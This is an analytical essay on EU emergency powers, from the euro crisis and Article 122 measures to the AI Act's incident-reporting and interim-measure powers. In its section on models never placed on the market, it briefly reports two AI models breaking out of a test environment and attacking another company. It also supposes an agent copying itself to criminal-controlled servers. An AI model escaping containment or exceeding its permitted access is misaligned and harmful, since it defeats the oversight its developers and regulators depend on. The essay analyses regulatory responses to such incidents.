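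Sea arrivals in Greece fell from about 57,000 in February 2016 to fewer than 4,000 in April. The EU-Turkey statement probably caused much of the drop, though countries along the Balkan route had closed it on 9 March, which also made the crossing less attractive. Greece returned only about 2,000 people to Turkey under the statement over the next four years, so its effect came mostly from deterrence and Turkish policing.

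The Council published this arrangement as a press release. Nobody had ratified it, and the Parliament had not given the consent that an EU treaty of this kind would normally need. Two Pakistanis and an Afghan who had reached Greece and feared being sent back asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. According to the text, "the EU and Turkey" had agreed, and it appeared on the website that the Council shares with the European Council. But the European Council argued that its meeting had ended on 17 March, and that the 27 or so leaders who met the Turkish prime minister in the same building the next day were representing their countries.

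The General Court accepted this in February 2017 and ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because it can review only the acts of EU institutions. It did not decide whether the statement was a binding agreement. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in 2018 because it found them too unclear to examine, so it never ruled on the main point.

The ESM was also outside the EU treaties, but it had its own ratified treaty, which the Court of Justice examined in *Pringle*. The refugees could challenge individual decisions in Greek courts, but no EU court ever assessed the arrangement itself. The arrangement was quicker to set up than an extra-treaty institution like the ESM, and even harder to review.

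### What Article 122 allows

Most of the EU's emergency economic measures since then rest on Article 122, whose two paragraphs have different purposes. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), a paper for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, sets out the text of both.

Article 122(1) lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", acting "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States", particularly when certain products, above all energy, are in short supply. Article 122(2), which fitted Greece poorly in 2010, allows financial help to a single member state that faces, or is seriously threatened with, severe difficulties beyond its control.

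Only the Commission can propose a measure under either paragraph of Article 122, and the Council decides by qualified majority. The European Parliament has no role under Article 122(1), even though a regulation adopted under it can override laws that the Parliament helped to pass. Under Article 122(2), the Council's president has to inform the Parliament after the Council has decided. Cinnirella points out in *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* that national parliaments lose influence too, because the Commission does not have to send them the proposal for scrutiny and the ministers deliberate in private.

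Article 122(1) does not mention an emergency. It gives shortages only as an example, after the words "in particular", and some lawyers have argued since the pandemic that the paragraph is a general basis for EU economic policy. That reading helps to defend the recovery fund, much of which paid for long-term projects such as railways and insulation. Cinnirella prefers the older view that the power is for emergencies only, and the case law, including *Balkan-Import-Export*, mostly supports him. A measure has to be urgent, temporary and aimed at a specific problem. The Commission's own lawyers took a similar view in June 2020, writing that the article "may not undermine or circumvent" the legal bases meant for normal times (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Article 122 TFEU as a legal basis for energy emergency measures*).

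The time limit apparently allows the Council to keep an emergency framework in place as long as each use of it is temporary. SURE ended after about two years, but the €60 billion fund that the EU set up over a weekend in May 2010 still legally exists. In practice, the ESM has replaced it.

The treaties contain several other emergency clauses, which Cinnirella compares with Article 122.

| Article | Situation | Who decides | Parliament's part |
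|---|---|---|---|
| 78(3) | Sudden arrival of people from outside the EU | Council, by qualified majority | Gives an opinion |
| 122(1) | Economic difficulties, especially shortages | Council, by qualified majority | None |
| 122(2) | Severe difficulties in one state, beyond its control | Council, by qualified majority | Receives information afterwards |
| 143(2) | Balance-of-payments trouble in a country outside the euro | Council, by qualified majority | None |
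| 222 | Terrorist attack or disaster that overwhelms a state | The affected state invokes it; the Council then adopts measures, by qualified majority except on defence | Receives information |
| 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union | Armed aggression | Each state chooses its own aid | None |

When an overwhelmed state invokes Article 222, the solidarity clause, the EU and the other members have to help, whereas under Articles 78, 122 and 143 the Council may decide to do nothing. Article 42(7) also obliges the states to help but sets out no procedure. When France invoked it after the Paris attacks, French officials had to ask each government separately what it would contribute. Some offered to join operations in Syria and Iraq, and others preferred to send more soldiers to other international missions.

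Older clauses instead let member states depart from EU rules by themselves. Article 347, for example, allows this in a war or a serious internal disturbance. Cinnirella sees the gradual addition of clauses that empower the EU as a move away from this model. But governments have kept the older clauses, and in March 2020 they used those first.

### From gas savings to defence loans

The Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 in the twelve years to 2022, according to Kreilinger. In 2022 and 2023 it adopted six, five of them about energy.

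The first regulation set a target for every country to cut its gas use by 15% over the winter. Ministers agreed on it on 26 July 2022, six days after the Commission proposed it, and formally adopted it on 5 August. They could move quickly partly because the target was voluntary. Diritti Comparati, an Italian comparative-law site, notes that it would become binding only if the Council agreed there was an acute supply emergency. The Council never did. Europe got through the winter, but mild weather and high prices also reduced gas use, so it is hard to tell how much the regulation contributed.

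Regulation 2022/1854, adopted on 6 October, went further by limiting the revenues of some power producers and imposing a "solidarity contribution" of at least 33% on the unusually high profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies. EU tax laws normally need unanimity, but calling the levy an emergency measure let the Council pass it by qualified majority. Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis* reports a Commission estimate that the levy would bring in about €28.7 billion for 2022 and 2023.

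Companies have been fighting the levy ever since. Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 122(1) was a valid basis for it (official notice reproduced in Infor.pl, 2024). The judges heard the case together with Irish and Italian ones on 9 June 2026 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Hearings*, 2026), about 18 months after the regulation expired at the end of 2024 (Vovk, *The uncertainty regarding the price cap levy*, 2026). If the companies win, governments may have to repay money they have long since spent on lower energy bills.

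In 2025, the Council used Article 122 for defence. On 19 March, the Commission proposed the SAFE programme, which borrows up to €150 billion on the markets, with the EU budget as security, and lends it to member states to buy weapons. The Council adopted the programme on 27 May. When the Parliament's legal committee objected to the use of an emergency clause, a Commission spokesman answered that "Europe faces an unprecedented security threat" (Euronews (2025)).

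The threat was real, but it justified bypassing the ordinary procedure only if that procedure would have been too slow. SAFE took 69 days from proposal to adoption. In 2023, the Parliament and the Council together passed a law to support ammunition factories in 78 days. In March 2020, the Parliament approved a change to the EU's regional funds 13 days after the Commission proposed it, with most members voting by email. The comparison isn't exact, because SAFE is far larger than the ammunition law and would probably have been more contentious, but it suggests that the Council saved weeks and acted alone partly to avoid amendments.

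The Parliament sued in August 2025 (case C-560/25; Council of the EU, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union*, 2025). It supported the loans but objected to their legal basis, and it asked the judges to keep the programme in force if they annulled the regulation (European Parliament, *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*). The case was still pending in May 2026, when the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that an annulment would not automatically stop the loans. The Commission would then have to propose a replacement under the ordinary procedure (Bonini, *Kubilius*, 2026). No judgment seems to have followed by early December 2026. Lending has continued, with one approval in late October (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026). Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*,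 expects the Court to uphold the regulation but warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

### The Russian assets

The EU stretched Article 122 furthest on 12 December 2025, when it used the article to freeze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely. It had first immobilised the money, about €210 billion, through sanctions in 2022. Because sanctions belong to foreign policy, all 27 governments had to agree to renew them every six months, and Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing.

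*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) banned all transfers of Russia's reserves as an emergency economic measure. The Council of the EU argued that Russia's war had already slowed the EU's growth. If Russia got its reserves back, it would probably spend them on the war and on sabotage, drones and cyberattacks in Europe, which would damage the economy further. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that the Council voted in writing, without a meeting, and adopted the regulation against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia.

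The regulation has no end date, although the Council calls the ban temporary. The ban stays until Russia has stopped the war, has paid reparations to Ukraine and no longer poses a serious economic risk to the EU, and the Council must then vote by qualified majority to lift it. A minority of governments can therefore keep the freeze in place by withholding their consent, whereas until December 2025 a single government could end it that way.

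Little about this emergency seems sudden, since the assets had been frozen for almost four years and everyone knew the renewal dates. The Council cited a "recent stark deterioration" in security, including drones over nine member states and heavy attacks on Ukraine's power supply, but the urgent danger was that a member state would veto the renewal. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the regulation but, according to Kreilinger, added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. The Russian central bank has challenged the regulation in court, and Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists the case as T-150/26. The bank claims that the Council needed unanimity, while the Commission says it is "fully confident" that the regulation is legal (Euronews (2026)).

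There is a good case for the freeze on its merits, since without it one or two governments could have handed Russia a large sum in wartime. But the Commission's lawyers had said in 2020 that Article 122 must not be a way around the normal legal bases, and it is fair to say the Council used it that way here.

### National reflex, common improvisation, later codification

The EU's response to the pandemic followed a sequence common in its crises. Governments protected their own populations within days, often in ways that harmed their neighbours. Within weeks they agreed on a common measure, usually by adapting an existing tool. Two to four years later, they wrote the improvised solution into law. The medical supplies framework of 2022 and the single market's emergency mode of 2024 both respond to the failures of March 2020. The response to the gas crisis followed much the same sequence. The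 Council set up joint gas purchasing as a one-year measure in December 2022, and it became a permanent, voluntary scheme in 2024.

The EU's response to refugees from Ukraine is the most encouraging exception. On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion, the Council unanimously gave people fleeing Ukraine the right to live and work in the EU without a normal asylum procedure. Neighbouring countries had already opened their borders. The Council could act so fast because it had a directive from 2001, written after the wars in Yugoslavia and never used before. By September 2025, the directive covered 4.3 million people. Sympathy for Ukraine mattered too. The Council had not used the same directive in 2015, when governments disagreed about whether to admit the refugees at all. Having a law ready seems to save time only if governments already agree on the aim.

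The case of the Russian assets does not fit the sequence either, because governments did not first respond individually. The Commission and most governments used an emergency clause to settle a dispute among the member states.

In the crisis on the border with Belarus, a common EU response never replaced national measures. In the summer of 2021, the Belarusian government began flying in migrants and steering them towards Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, which declared emergencies and pushed many of the migrants back. That December, the Commission proposed temporary common rules under Article 78(3). The Council needed only a qualified majority to adopt them but never did. Hollander and van Loon find that the Commission gave the border states considerable leeway to act alone, which hindered a common response under EU law. Those states had probably lost interest in the proposal because they had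 already taken wider powers than it offered. A national authority that has blocked an AI system on its own may likewise see little reason to accept a milder common rule.

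## What did emergency rule cost the EU in legitimacy?

A loss of legitimacy here means a loss of legal accountability, democratic control or public acceptance caused by how authorities handled a crisis. These losses can occur separately. For example, voters may hate a measure that every parliament has approved. They also require different evidence. Legal accountability depends on which cases judges will hear, and democratic control depends on who could have changed or refused a decision. Opinion polls give at least a rough idea of public acceptance.

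### Measures that courts and parliaments could hardly review

People who lost wages, pensions or savings under a rescue programme often had trouble finding a decision to challenge. Their government said it was carrying out an agreement with the lenders, while the lenders said the government had made the law. The Court of Justice had also ruled in *Pringle* that the Charter of Fundamental Rights did not apply to the creation of the ESM. In 2016 it ruled in *Ledra Advertising*, a case brought by Cypriot bank depositors, that the Commission must still respect the Charter when it signs loan conditions for the ESM. The depositors lost the case, however, because the judges accepted that saving the banking system justified the harm to their savings. In 2020 the Court ruled that nobody can claim damages from the EU over what the Eurogroup decides, since it is only an informal meeting of ministers,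 but people can still sue over what the Commission or the Council does afterwards.

White's *Emergency Europe* describes parliaments' role as mainly retrospective, because they could approve or reject a package but had little chance to shape it. Romania's government took an international loan in 2009, then raised sales tax and cut public-sector wages by a quarter, largely without parliamentary debate.

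The German government wanted a small committee to approve urgent rescue measures in place of the full parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped this, and in 2012 it ruled that the committee could act alone only on bond purchases that had to stay secret to work. The government had evidently overstated the urgency.

### Decisions by informal and unelected bodies

The Eurogroup and the Troika gained influence over budgets but no matching duty to explain themselves. *Confronting Emergency Politics* (Hogan, 2022), a review of White's book on emergency politics, quotes White as saying that the Eurogroup "deliberately eschewed" anything like a defined code for its work.

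The ECB also went beyond its formal role. In August 2011 Trichet wrote to the leaders of Italy and Spain, urging them to cut their deficits quickly, and within days the ECB began buying both countries' bonds. The treaties give governments little protection against such instructions, although they do protect the ECB from instructions by governments.

White also describes outside pressure on national politics. When the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a rescue package in 2011, other European leaders pressed him so hard that he dropped it, and he resigned soon after. Schäuble later suggested that Greece postpone its 2012 election. In Italy, Mario Monti's government of unelected experts issued a decree with deep spending cuts seventeen days after taking office. But as White acknowledges, Monti had the support of most of parliament and did well in the polls, so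 his government was not simply imposed from outside.

### White's argument against rule by necessity

In *Politics of last resort* (2019), White argues that leaders govern by emergency because they are weak. Economic actors have gained power over them, and their ties to voters have loosened. They need less consent for a policy if they can present it as necessary for survival, and the EU's loosely shared power does little to constrain them.

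Responsibility then becomes hard to trace. A finance minister can blame the Troika, the Troika can blame the Eurogroup, and the Eurogroup can blame the markets, and each may be partly right. A downgrade by a rating agency can also determine how quickly everyone else has to act, even though the agency does not choose policies.

White mainly objects that the language of necessity hides a choice. Leaders who said there was no alternative to austerity had put the stability of the currency and the banks ahead of living standards in the debtor countries. They may have had good reasons, but they should have had to defend that ranking against people who disagreed. White notes that some theorists accept emergency rule only if it restores the previous order, ends soon, and leaves those in charge answerable to voters. The Fiscal Compact fails at least the first two conditions. Merkel presented it as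 an advantage that "new majorities in a parliament" could not undo its budget limits.

White also claims that emergency rule creates an opposition "in its mirror image". If a government may break rules to save the euro, its opponents can claim a right to break them to save the nation. The party Alternative for Germany, founded in 2013, chose its name in answer to Merkel's claim that the rescues were "without alternative". Hungary's government declared a "state of crisis due to mass migration" in 2015 and renewed it for years. These cases fit the argument but do not show how much EU emergency rule contributed to them. Populist parties also grew in countries such as Sweden, which had no rescue programme, and the Hungarian government had been weakening checks on its power since 2010.

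In the forum by Heupel and colleagues, the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi disputes White's view that leaders escaped their voters' control. Germans were almost evenly split in 2010 on helping a member state in trouble, and by early 2012 they opposed bailouts for indebted countries by 61% to 28%. Merkel's position was about as generous as the typical German voter would tolerate. Across 24 countries, governments were also more likely to take a hard line where more of the public favoured spending cuts. He argues that the problem was that each leader answered only to their own country's voters, although the decisions affected voters in all the countries. He estimates from survey data that aid combined with economic stimulus would have had more support across the EU than any other option, though not an absolute majority.

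Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that matching the polls is not enough, because democracy also requires open procedures and a chance for opposition to form. They add that Greece was in effect under the emergency rule of the Troika and Germany. Both sides seem partly right to me, because German voters had a good deal of influence over German policy, which then left Greek voters with little influence over Greek policy.

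### The Greek referendum of July 2015

In January 2015, Greeks elected the left-wing party Syriza, which had promised to end austerity. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, spent five months negotiating with the lenders as the rescue programme ran out. Early on 27 June he announced a referendum for 5 July on whether to accept the lenders' latest terms. The other euro countries refused to extend the programme past 30 June, so the offer lapsed before the vote. On 28 June the ECB declined to raise its limit on emergency credit for Greek banks. The government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day per person.

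About 61% voted no. Eight days after the vote, Tsipras accepted a new programme, worth up to €86 billion, on terms that many Greeks considered at least as harsh as those voters had rejected. In a statement dated 12 July, the euro leaders gave the Greek parliament until 15 July to pass the first laws, including changes to sales tax and pensions. They also required the government to agree relevant bills with the lenders' institutions before sending them to parliament.

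White, as quoted in the forum, considers the referendum "a form of authorization", even though Syriza did little with it. When Syriza's finance minister invoked his party's mandate in the negotiations, Schäuble answered, "It is my mandate against yours." His reply was fair up to a point, because Greek voters could refuse a loan but could not oblige eighteen other democracies to offer a better one, and the German parliament voted on the new programme as well. The ballot also left out the most important question, whether Greeks would rather leave the euro than accept the conditions. Greeks re-elected Tsipras in September.

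Still, the lenders chose to impose much of the time pressure. They could have extended the old programme by a week or two at little cost, and once Tsipras had given in, they arranged the short-term loan under Article 122 within days. Tsipras also made things worse by using up five months and then giving voters eight days to judge a set of technical documents. The vote could have given the eventual agreement some democratic support, but Greeks learned instead that a clear majority made almost no difference to the terms.

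### Why some emergency powers last and others shrink

Temporary emergency powers often become permanent, a process called entrenchment, but not always. Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation, as summarised in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, is that after a crisis, those who gained from the new powers try to keep them and those who lost try to remove them. Each side has to persuade a wider audience that the powers are or are not proportionate. He calls the outcome a "ratchet" if the audience accepts the powers and a "rollback" if it forces concessions.

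He argues that each side's credibility depends on the circumstances. A claim of necessity is more convincing while people still feel threatened, and it helps if the measure has visibly worked. Opponents are most convincing when the measure violates widely accepted individual rights.

He mainly compares two powers that the United Nations Security Council assumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council began to impose general laws on all countries, and kept that power because fear of terrorism remained high and the burden fell on states. It also froze the money of terrorism suspects without giving them any way to appeal. By about 2006 the fear had faded, and critics could point to named people who had lost basic rights. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the EU measures that carried out these sanctions, and the Security Council gradually added safeguards. The most powerful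 states supported both practices, so their preferences alone cannot explain the difference in outcome.

The theory fits the ECB's bond-buying promise of 2012 quite well. Both debtor and creditor governments supported it, it calmed the markets, and it did not visibly take away anyone's rights. In 2022 the ECB created another bond-buying programme, which does not even require a country to enter an ESM programme first. But the theory may put too much weight on persuasion. In the same forum, Monika Heupel shows how the Security Council also made its new powers look ordinary by copying familiar reporting routines and giving potential critics a role. Within the EU, unanimity rules also protect existing arrangements, since one government can block the abolition of an institution like the ESM without persuading anyone that it is still necessary.

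If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an emergency power over AI would probably last longest if it burdened companies rather than identifiable people and the public kept hearing about new incidents. Neither condition has much to do with whether the power is still useful.

### Trust before, during and after the crisis

In its regular Eurobarometer opinion survey, the European Commission asks people whether they "tend to trust" the EU. The 2007 and 2012 figures below come from ECFR's *The continent-wide rise of Euroscepticism*, and the 2026 figures come from the Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026).

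| Country | Position in the euro crisis | May 2007 | November 2012 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Borrower | 63% | 18% | 36% |
| Cyprus | Borrower | 61% | 31% | 39% |
| Portugal | Borrower | 65% | 34% | 79% |
| France | Lender | 51% | 34% | 38% |
| Slovakia | Lender | 66% | 45% | 48% |
| Slovenia | Lender | 68% | 39% | 39% |
| Denmark | Outside the euro | 65% | 48% | 73% |
| Sweden | Outside the euro | 56% | 33% | 69% |

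Over the same five years, trust in the EU fell by 45 points in Spain and 26 in Germany. Across the EU, the share of people who distrusted it rose from 32% in early 2007 to 60% in spring 2013, according to the American broadcaster VOA. By spring 2026, that share had fallen to 43%, and 51% trusted the EU.

People in borrowing and lending countries lost trust in the EU for opposite reasons. Debomy (2016) notes that people in Greece and Ireland saw the EU as a vehicle for austerity, while people in Finland and Slovakia thought it was forcing them to be too generous. But trust fell by 23 points even in Sweden, which had neither the euro nor a rescue programme, so part of the decline must have had other causes.

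The contrast between Greece and Portugal is even clearer on another Eurobarometer question, whether EU membership is a good thing for the respondent's country. In autumn 2013, 34% of Greeks and 36% of Portuguese said it was, according to Eurobarometer's *Effects of the economic and financial crisis on European public opinion*. In 2026 the figure was still 34% in Greece but above 80% in Portugal, according to Debomy's *Public opinion and the EU in the age of Trump's decrees* (2026). Yet Greeks are among the strongest supporters of taking more decisions at EU level. Debomy reads this as disappointed hope in the EU more than rejection of it.

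### Did people object to the handling or to the recession?

Incomes fell at the same time as the Troika arrived, so polls alone cannot show whether people resented the lost income or the Troika. The timing offers a small clue. Debomy's *EU no, euro yes?* (2013) finds that support for the EU had been declining since 2007 but dropped much faster in 2011, after the worst of the global recession and during the rescues. Democratic Audit's *The handling of the Eurozone crisis has undermined confidence in democracy* (2014) measures support for national democracy by satisfaction with democracy and trust in parliament. On average across 26 countries, the share of people who tended to support their democracy fell from 48% in late 2007 to 40% in late 2011. The article argues that the severity of the recession does not fully explain this fall.

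Schraff and Schimmelfennig (2019) used generalised synthetic control to try to isolate the effect of the bailouts. This method uses data from countries without a bailout to estimate how opinion in a bailed-out country would have developed without one, and treats the gap between that estimate and the real figures as the effect. They found that bailouts lowered both satisfaction with democracy and election turnout, but the effects disappeared after several years and differed greatly between countries. A later chapter, *Light at the end of the tunnel* (2020), also found a strong initial effect on satisfaction that shrank substantially with time.

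By contrast, an analysis on an LSE blog found that people's view of the economy mattered most for trust, and that holding international institutions responsible for economic policy did not make people less trusting.

I think these findings conflict less than they seem to. The loan conditions required spending cuts, which deepened the recession, so people who judged the EU by the economy were partly judging its handling of the crisis. It is much less clear that many of them objected to the procedure itself. A rescue by the same informal bodies on gentler terms would probably have reduced trust in the EU much less, though it would have been just as hard to challenge in court.

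### The defence by results

Defenders of the rescues can argue that the rescues kept the currency together, and that its collapse would have damaged democracy far more than the Troika did. Support for the euro is now 74% across the EU, the highest since notes and coins were introduced in 2002. In the European Parliament's *EU-wide survey* (2026), 59% said they were satisfied with how democracy works in the EU, which equals the record. More people also trust the EU than trust national governments, which 37% trust.

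European leaders also learned from the euro crisis. In the pandemic they borrowed together and gave out much of the money as grants, without sending a Troika anywhere. Hogan recounts that Paolo Gentiloni, then the EU's economy commissioner, called the austerity in Ireland a "mistake". In 2013 the EU had passed a regulation that gave the Troika's procedure a basis in EU law and the Parliament some right to question those involved. But the governments did not adopt a 2017 Commission proposal to bring the ESM itself into EU law.

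The defence is strong on public acceptance, because the loss of trust was temporary in most countries and Portugal shows that even a harsh programme need not do lasting damage. It is a weaker excuse for the gaps in legal and democratic control, since a recovery in the polls does not give anyone access to a court. The recovery may also have little to do with how leaders handled the euro crisis. Debomy links it partly to external threats, which have made people value the EU as protection. Pagnoncelli (2026), in *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection*, describes a Union that people see as "necessary but distant".

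### Costs of speed and costs of choice

A simple way to tell necessary losses of scrutiny from avoidable ones is to ask whether more scrutiny would have made the decision come too late. On the weekend of 7 to 10 May 2010 it probably would have, because no parliament could have examined the rescue plan before the markets opened. The same defence applies to the ECB's first bond purchases.

The Eurogroup met regularly for years, so haste does not explain its secrecy. In 2016 it began to publish its agendas and summaries of its discussions, with no obvious loss of speed, and it could have done so much earlier. Nor does haste explain why leaders gave parliaments so little control over the permanent fund, which they had more than a year to design. The delay in writing down Greece's debt arguably hurt the country more than any other decision. Private lenders took losses only in 2012, and Hogan argues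 that an earlier write-down would have spared Greeks much of the austerity. In the spring of 2010, leaders had some reason to fear that a default would spread to other countries, but that fear became a weaker excuse with each month they had to prepare.

Some costs came from the requirement that treaty changes be unanimous, rather than from haste or free choice. Leaders who could not get unanimous consent went around the treaties. They might well have accepted more scrutiny if the lawful route had been open to them.

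Officials who ordered an AI system shut down in the first hours of an incident would have much the same excuse as those who made the decisions that weekend in May. The excuse would weaken within days, once they had time to show a court their evidence, set an end date for the order and decide who should bear the losses.

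## What could EU authorities order in the first days of an AI failure?

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In an urgent case the Commission can also order a company to keep a model off the European market. But in the first days it would depend heavily on the developer to learn what had happened, and most of its powers concern products on sale, while the danger comes from software that is already running.

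### Who has to report, and when

According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, an event is a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system directly or indirectly kills someone or badly harms people's health, property or the environment. Breaches of fundamental rights also count, and so does a disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report such incidents to national authorities under Article 73. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable general-purpose models, must report them to the AI Office under Article 55. The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on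 reporting covers only high-risk systems.

For now, the Article 73 duty to report to national authorities probably has no practical effect. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it is hard to see which companies it binds until the AI Act's definition of "high-risk" takes effect. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplified and delayed parts of the Act, postponed that definition along with the other high-risk rules. The rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026).

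Article 55, which is in force, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this wording. The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

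| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A company can take five times as long to report a death as a blackout, probably because a failing power grid can still get worse and because it often takes longer to establish what part a chatbot or an agent played in someone's death.

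The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. This can be well after the victims notice the harm. *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, a compliance guide, describes awareness as gradual: a customer reports an anomaly, engineers investigate and lawyers review the findings.

The word "irreversible" is also open to dispute. If a hospital's computers fail for three days and then recover, the disruption was serious but arguably reversible. The developer could then treat the event as a cybersecurity breach and take five days, or as harm to health and take fifteen.

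The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response so far and what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. So in the first days, the regulator may get both its main account of the incident and its first advice on how to respond from the company whose model caused it.

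A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, can argue about what "undue delay" means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the European Commission's enforcement procedure, starts the Act's own deadlines on the next working day, so a company with two days to report something it learned on Friday evening would have until Tuesday night. It is unclear whether the Code's deadlines work the same way.

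### From questions to a recall

Once the AI Office knows of an incident, it can demand documents and information from the developer under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

The rules give the Commission strong powers to evaluate a model. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the servers the model runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the officials are testing. The Commission sets the deadline, with no minimum period. It can appoint outside experts without a lengthy selection if they already sit on the Act's scientific panel.

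Under Article 93, reproduced in full on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers there binding.

Read literally, Article 93 oddly sets a stricter condition for requesting a better filter than for requesting a recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall without any evaluation, as long as the step is "necessary and appropriate". A developer would answer that a recall without evidence is disproportionate, and the Court of Justice might well agree.

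If a company refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and let its outside lawyers see the file. Large companies rarely defy a regulator openly, but one that did would not be fined for several weeks.

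### The interim measures

The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which is the closest thing in EU law to a shutdown order for such models. The Commission has had this power since the rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

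The trigger has two parts. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act. An infringement could be hard to show, because a model can do great harm even if its developer has broken no rule. The Commission would probably argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, but in the first hours it might have little evidence for this beyond the incident itself.

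The paragraph on interim measures does not require the Commission to hear the company first, and it contains no sunset clause or maximum duration. Its legal basis could also be challenged. The AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. It only lets the Commission set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and the Commission put the new power into those arrangements. A developer could object that the Commission cannot give itself a power that the Parliament and the Council did not grant.

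The Commission has a good precedent for its new power in *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the legislation did not provide for them, as long as they were urgent, temporary and open to judicial review. The new power thus resembles the flexible readings of the treaties in earlier crises. An important difference is that the Commission published it before anyone needed it.

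Experience in other fields suggests that, in an AI incident, a credible threat of interim measures would probably work sooner than the order itself. In 2019, the Commission imposed interim measures in a competition case for the first time in 18 years, and its order against the chip maker Broadcom came almost four months after its formal objections. In April 2024, it threatened to suspend a rewards programme in the app TikTok Lite, and TikTok withdrew the programme within the two days it was given to respond.

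### Models that were never on the market

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer still testing a model in its own laboratory has not placed it on the market, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before release. But a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports.

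The gap is narrower for companies that have signed the Code, because they have promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Act's preamble also exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use does not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an escaped agent affects those rights if it damages a hospital's records.

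Neither argument is much help with a model that a company never intends to offer in Europe. A ban on sales would also have no effect on a model that nobody is selling. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling an AI system, but only one that the provider has already supplied to users. If an agent has copied itself to servers that a criminal controls, the Commission can send an order to the developer, who may be unable to carry it out. Similarly, if the Commission had the Chinese model Kimi K3 withdrawn, everyone who had downloaded its published weights could keep using it.

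### What changed for national authorities

An AI agent usually consists of a model and a system built around it, and the European Commission has confirmed that the rules for both apply to agents. This matters in an emergency because authorities have stronger powers over systems than over models.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that take unsafe toys and machines off the market, can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They normally evaluate the system first, then give the company at most 15 working days to act. If the company does nothing, they can ban the system in their own country. Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object.

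General product law lets authorities act faster. An authority usually has to give a company at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure, but it can act first and hear from the company afterwards if the matter is urgent for health or safety reasons. It can also order an internet company to block access to a website if there is no other way to stop a serious risk.

Many of these powers moved to Brussels on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would cover most chatbots and agents that the leading developers sell. The Office is also responsible for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities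 keep responsibility for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that controls critical infrastructure, and most uses by police, border agencies, banks and courts.

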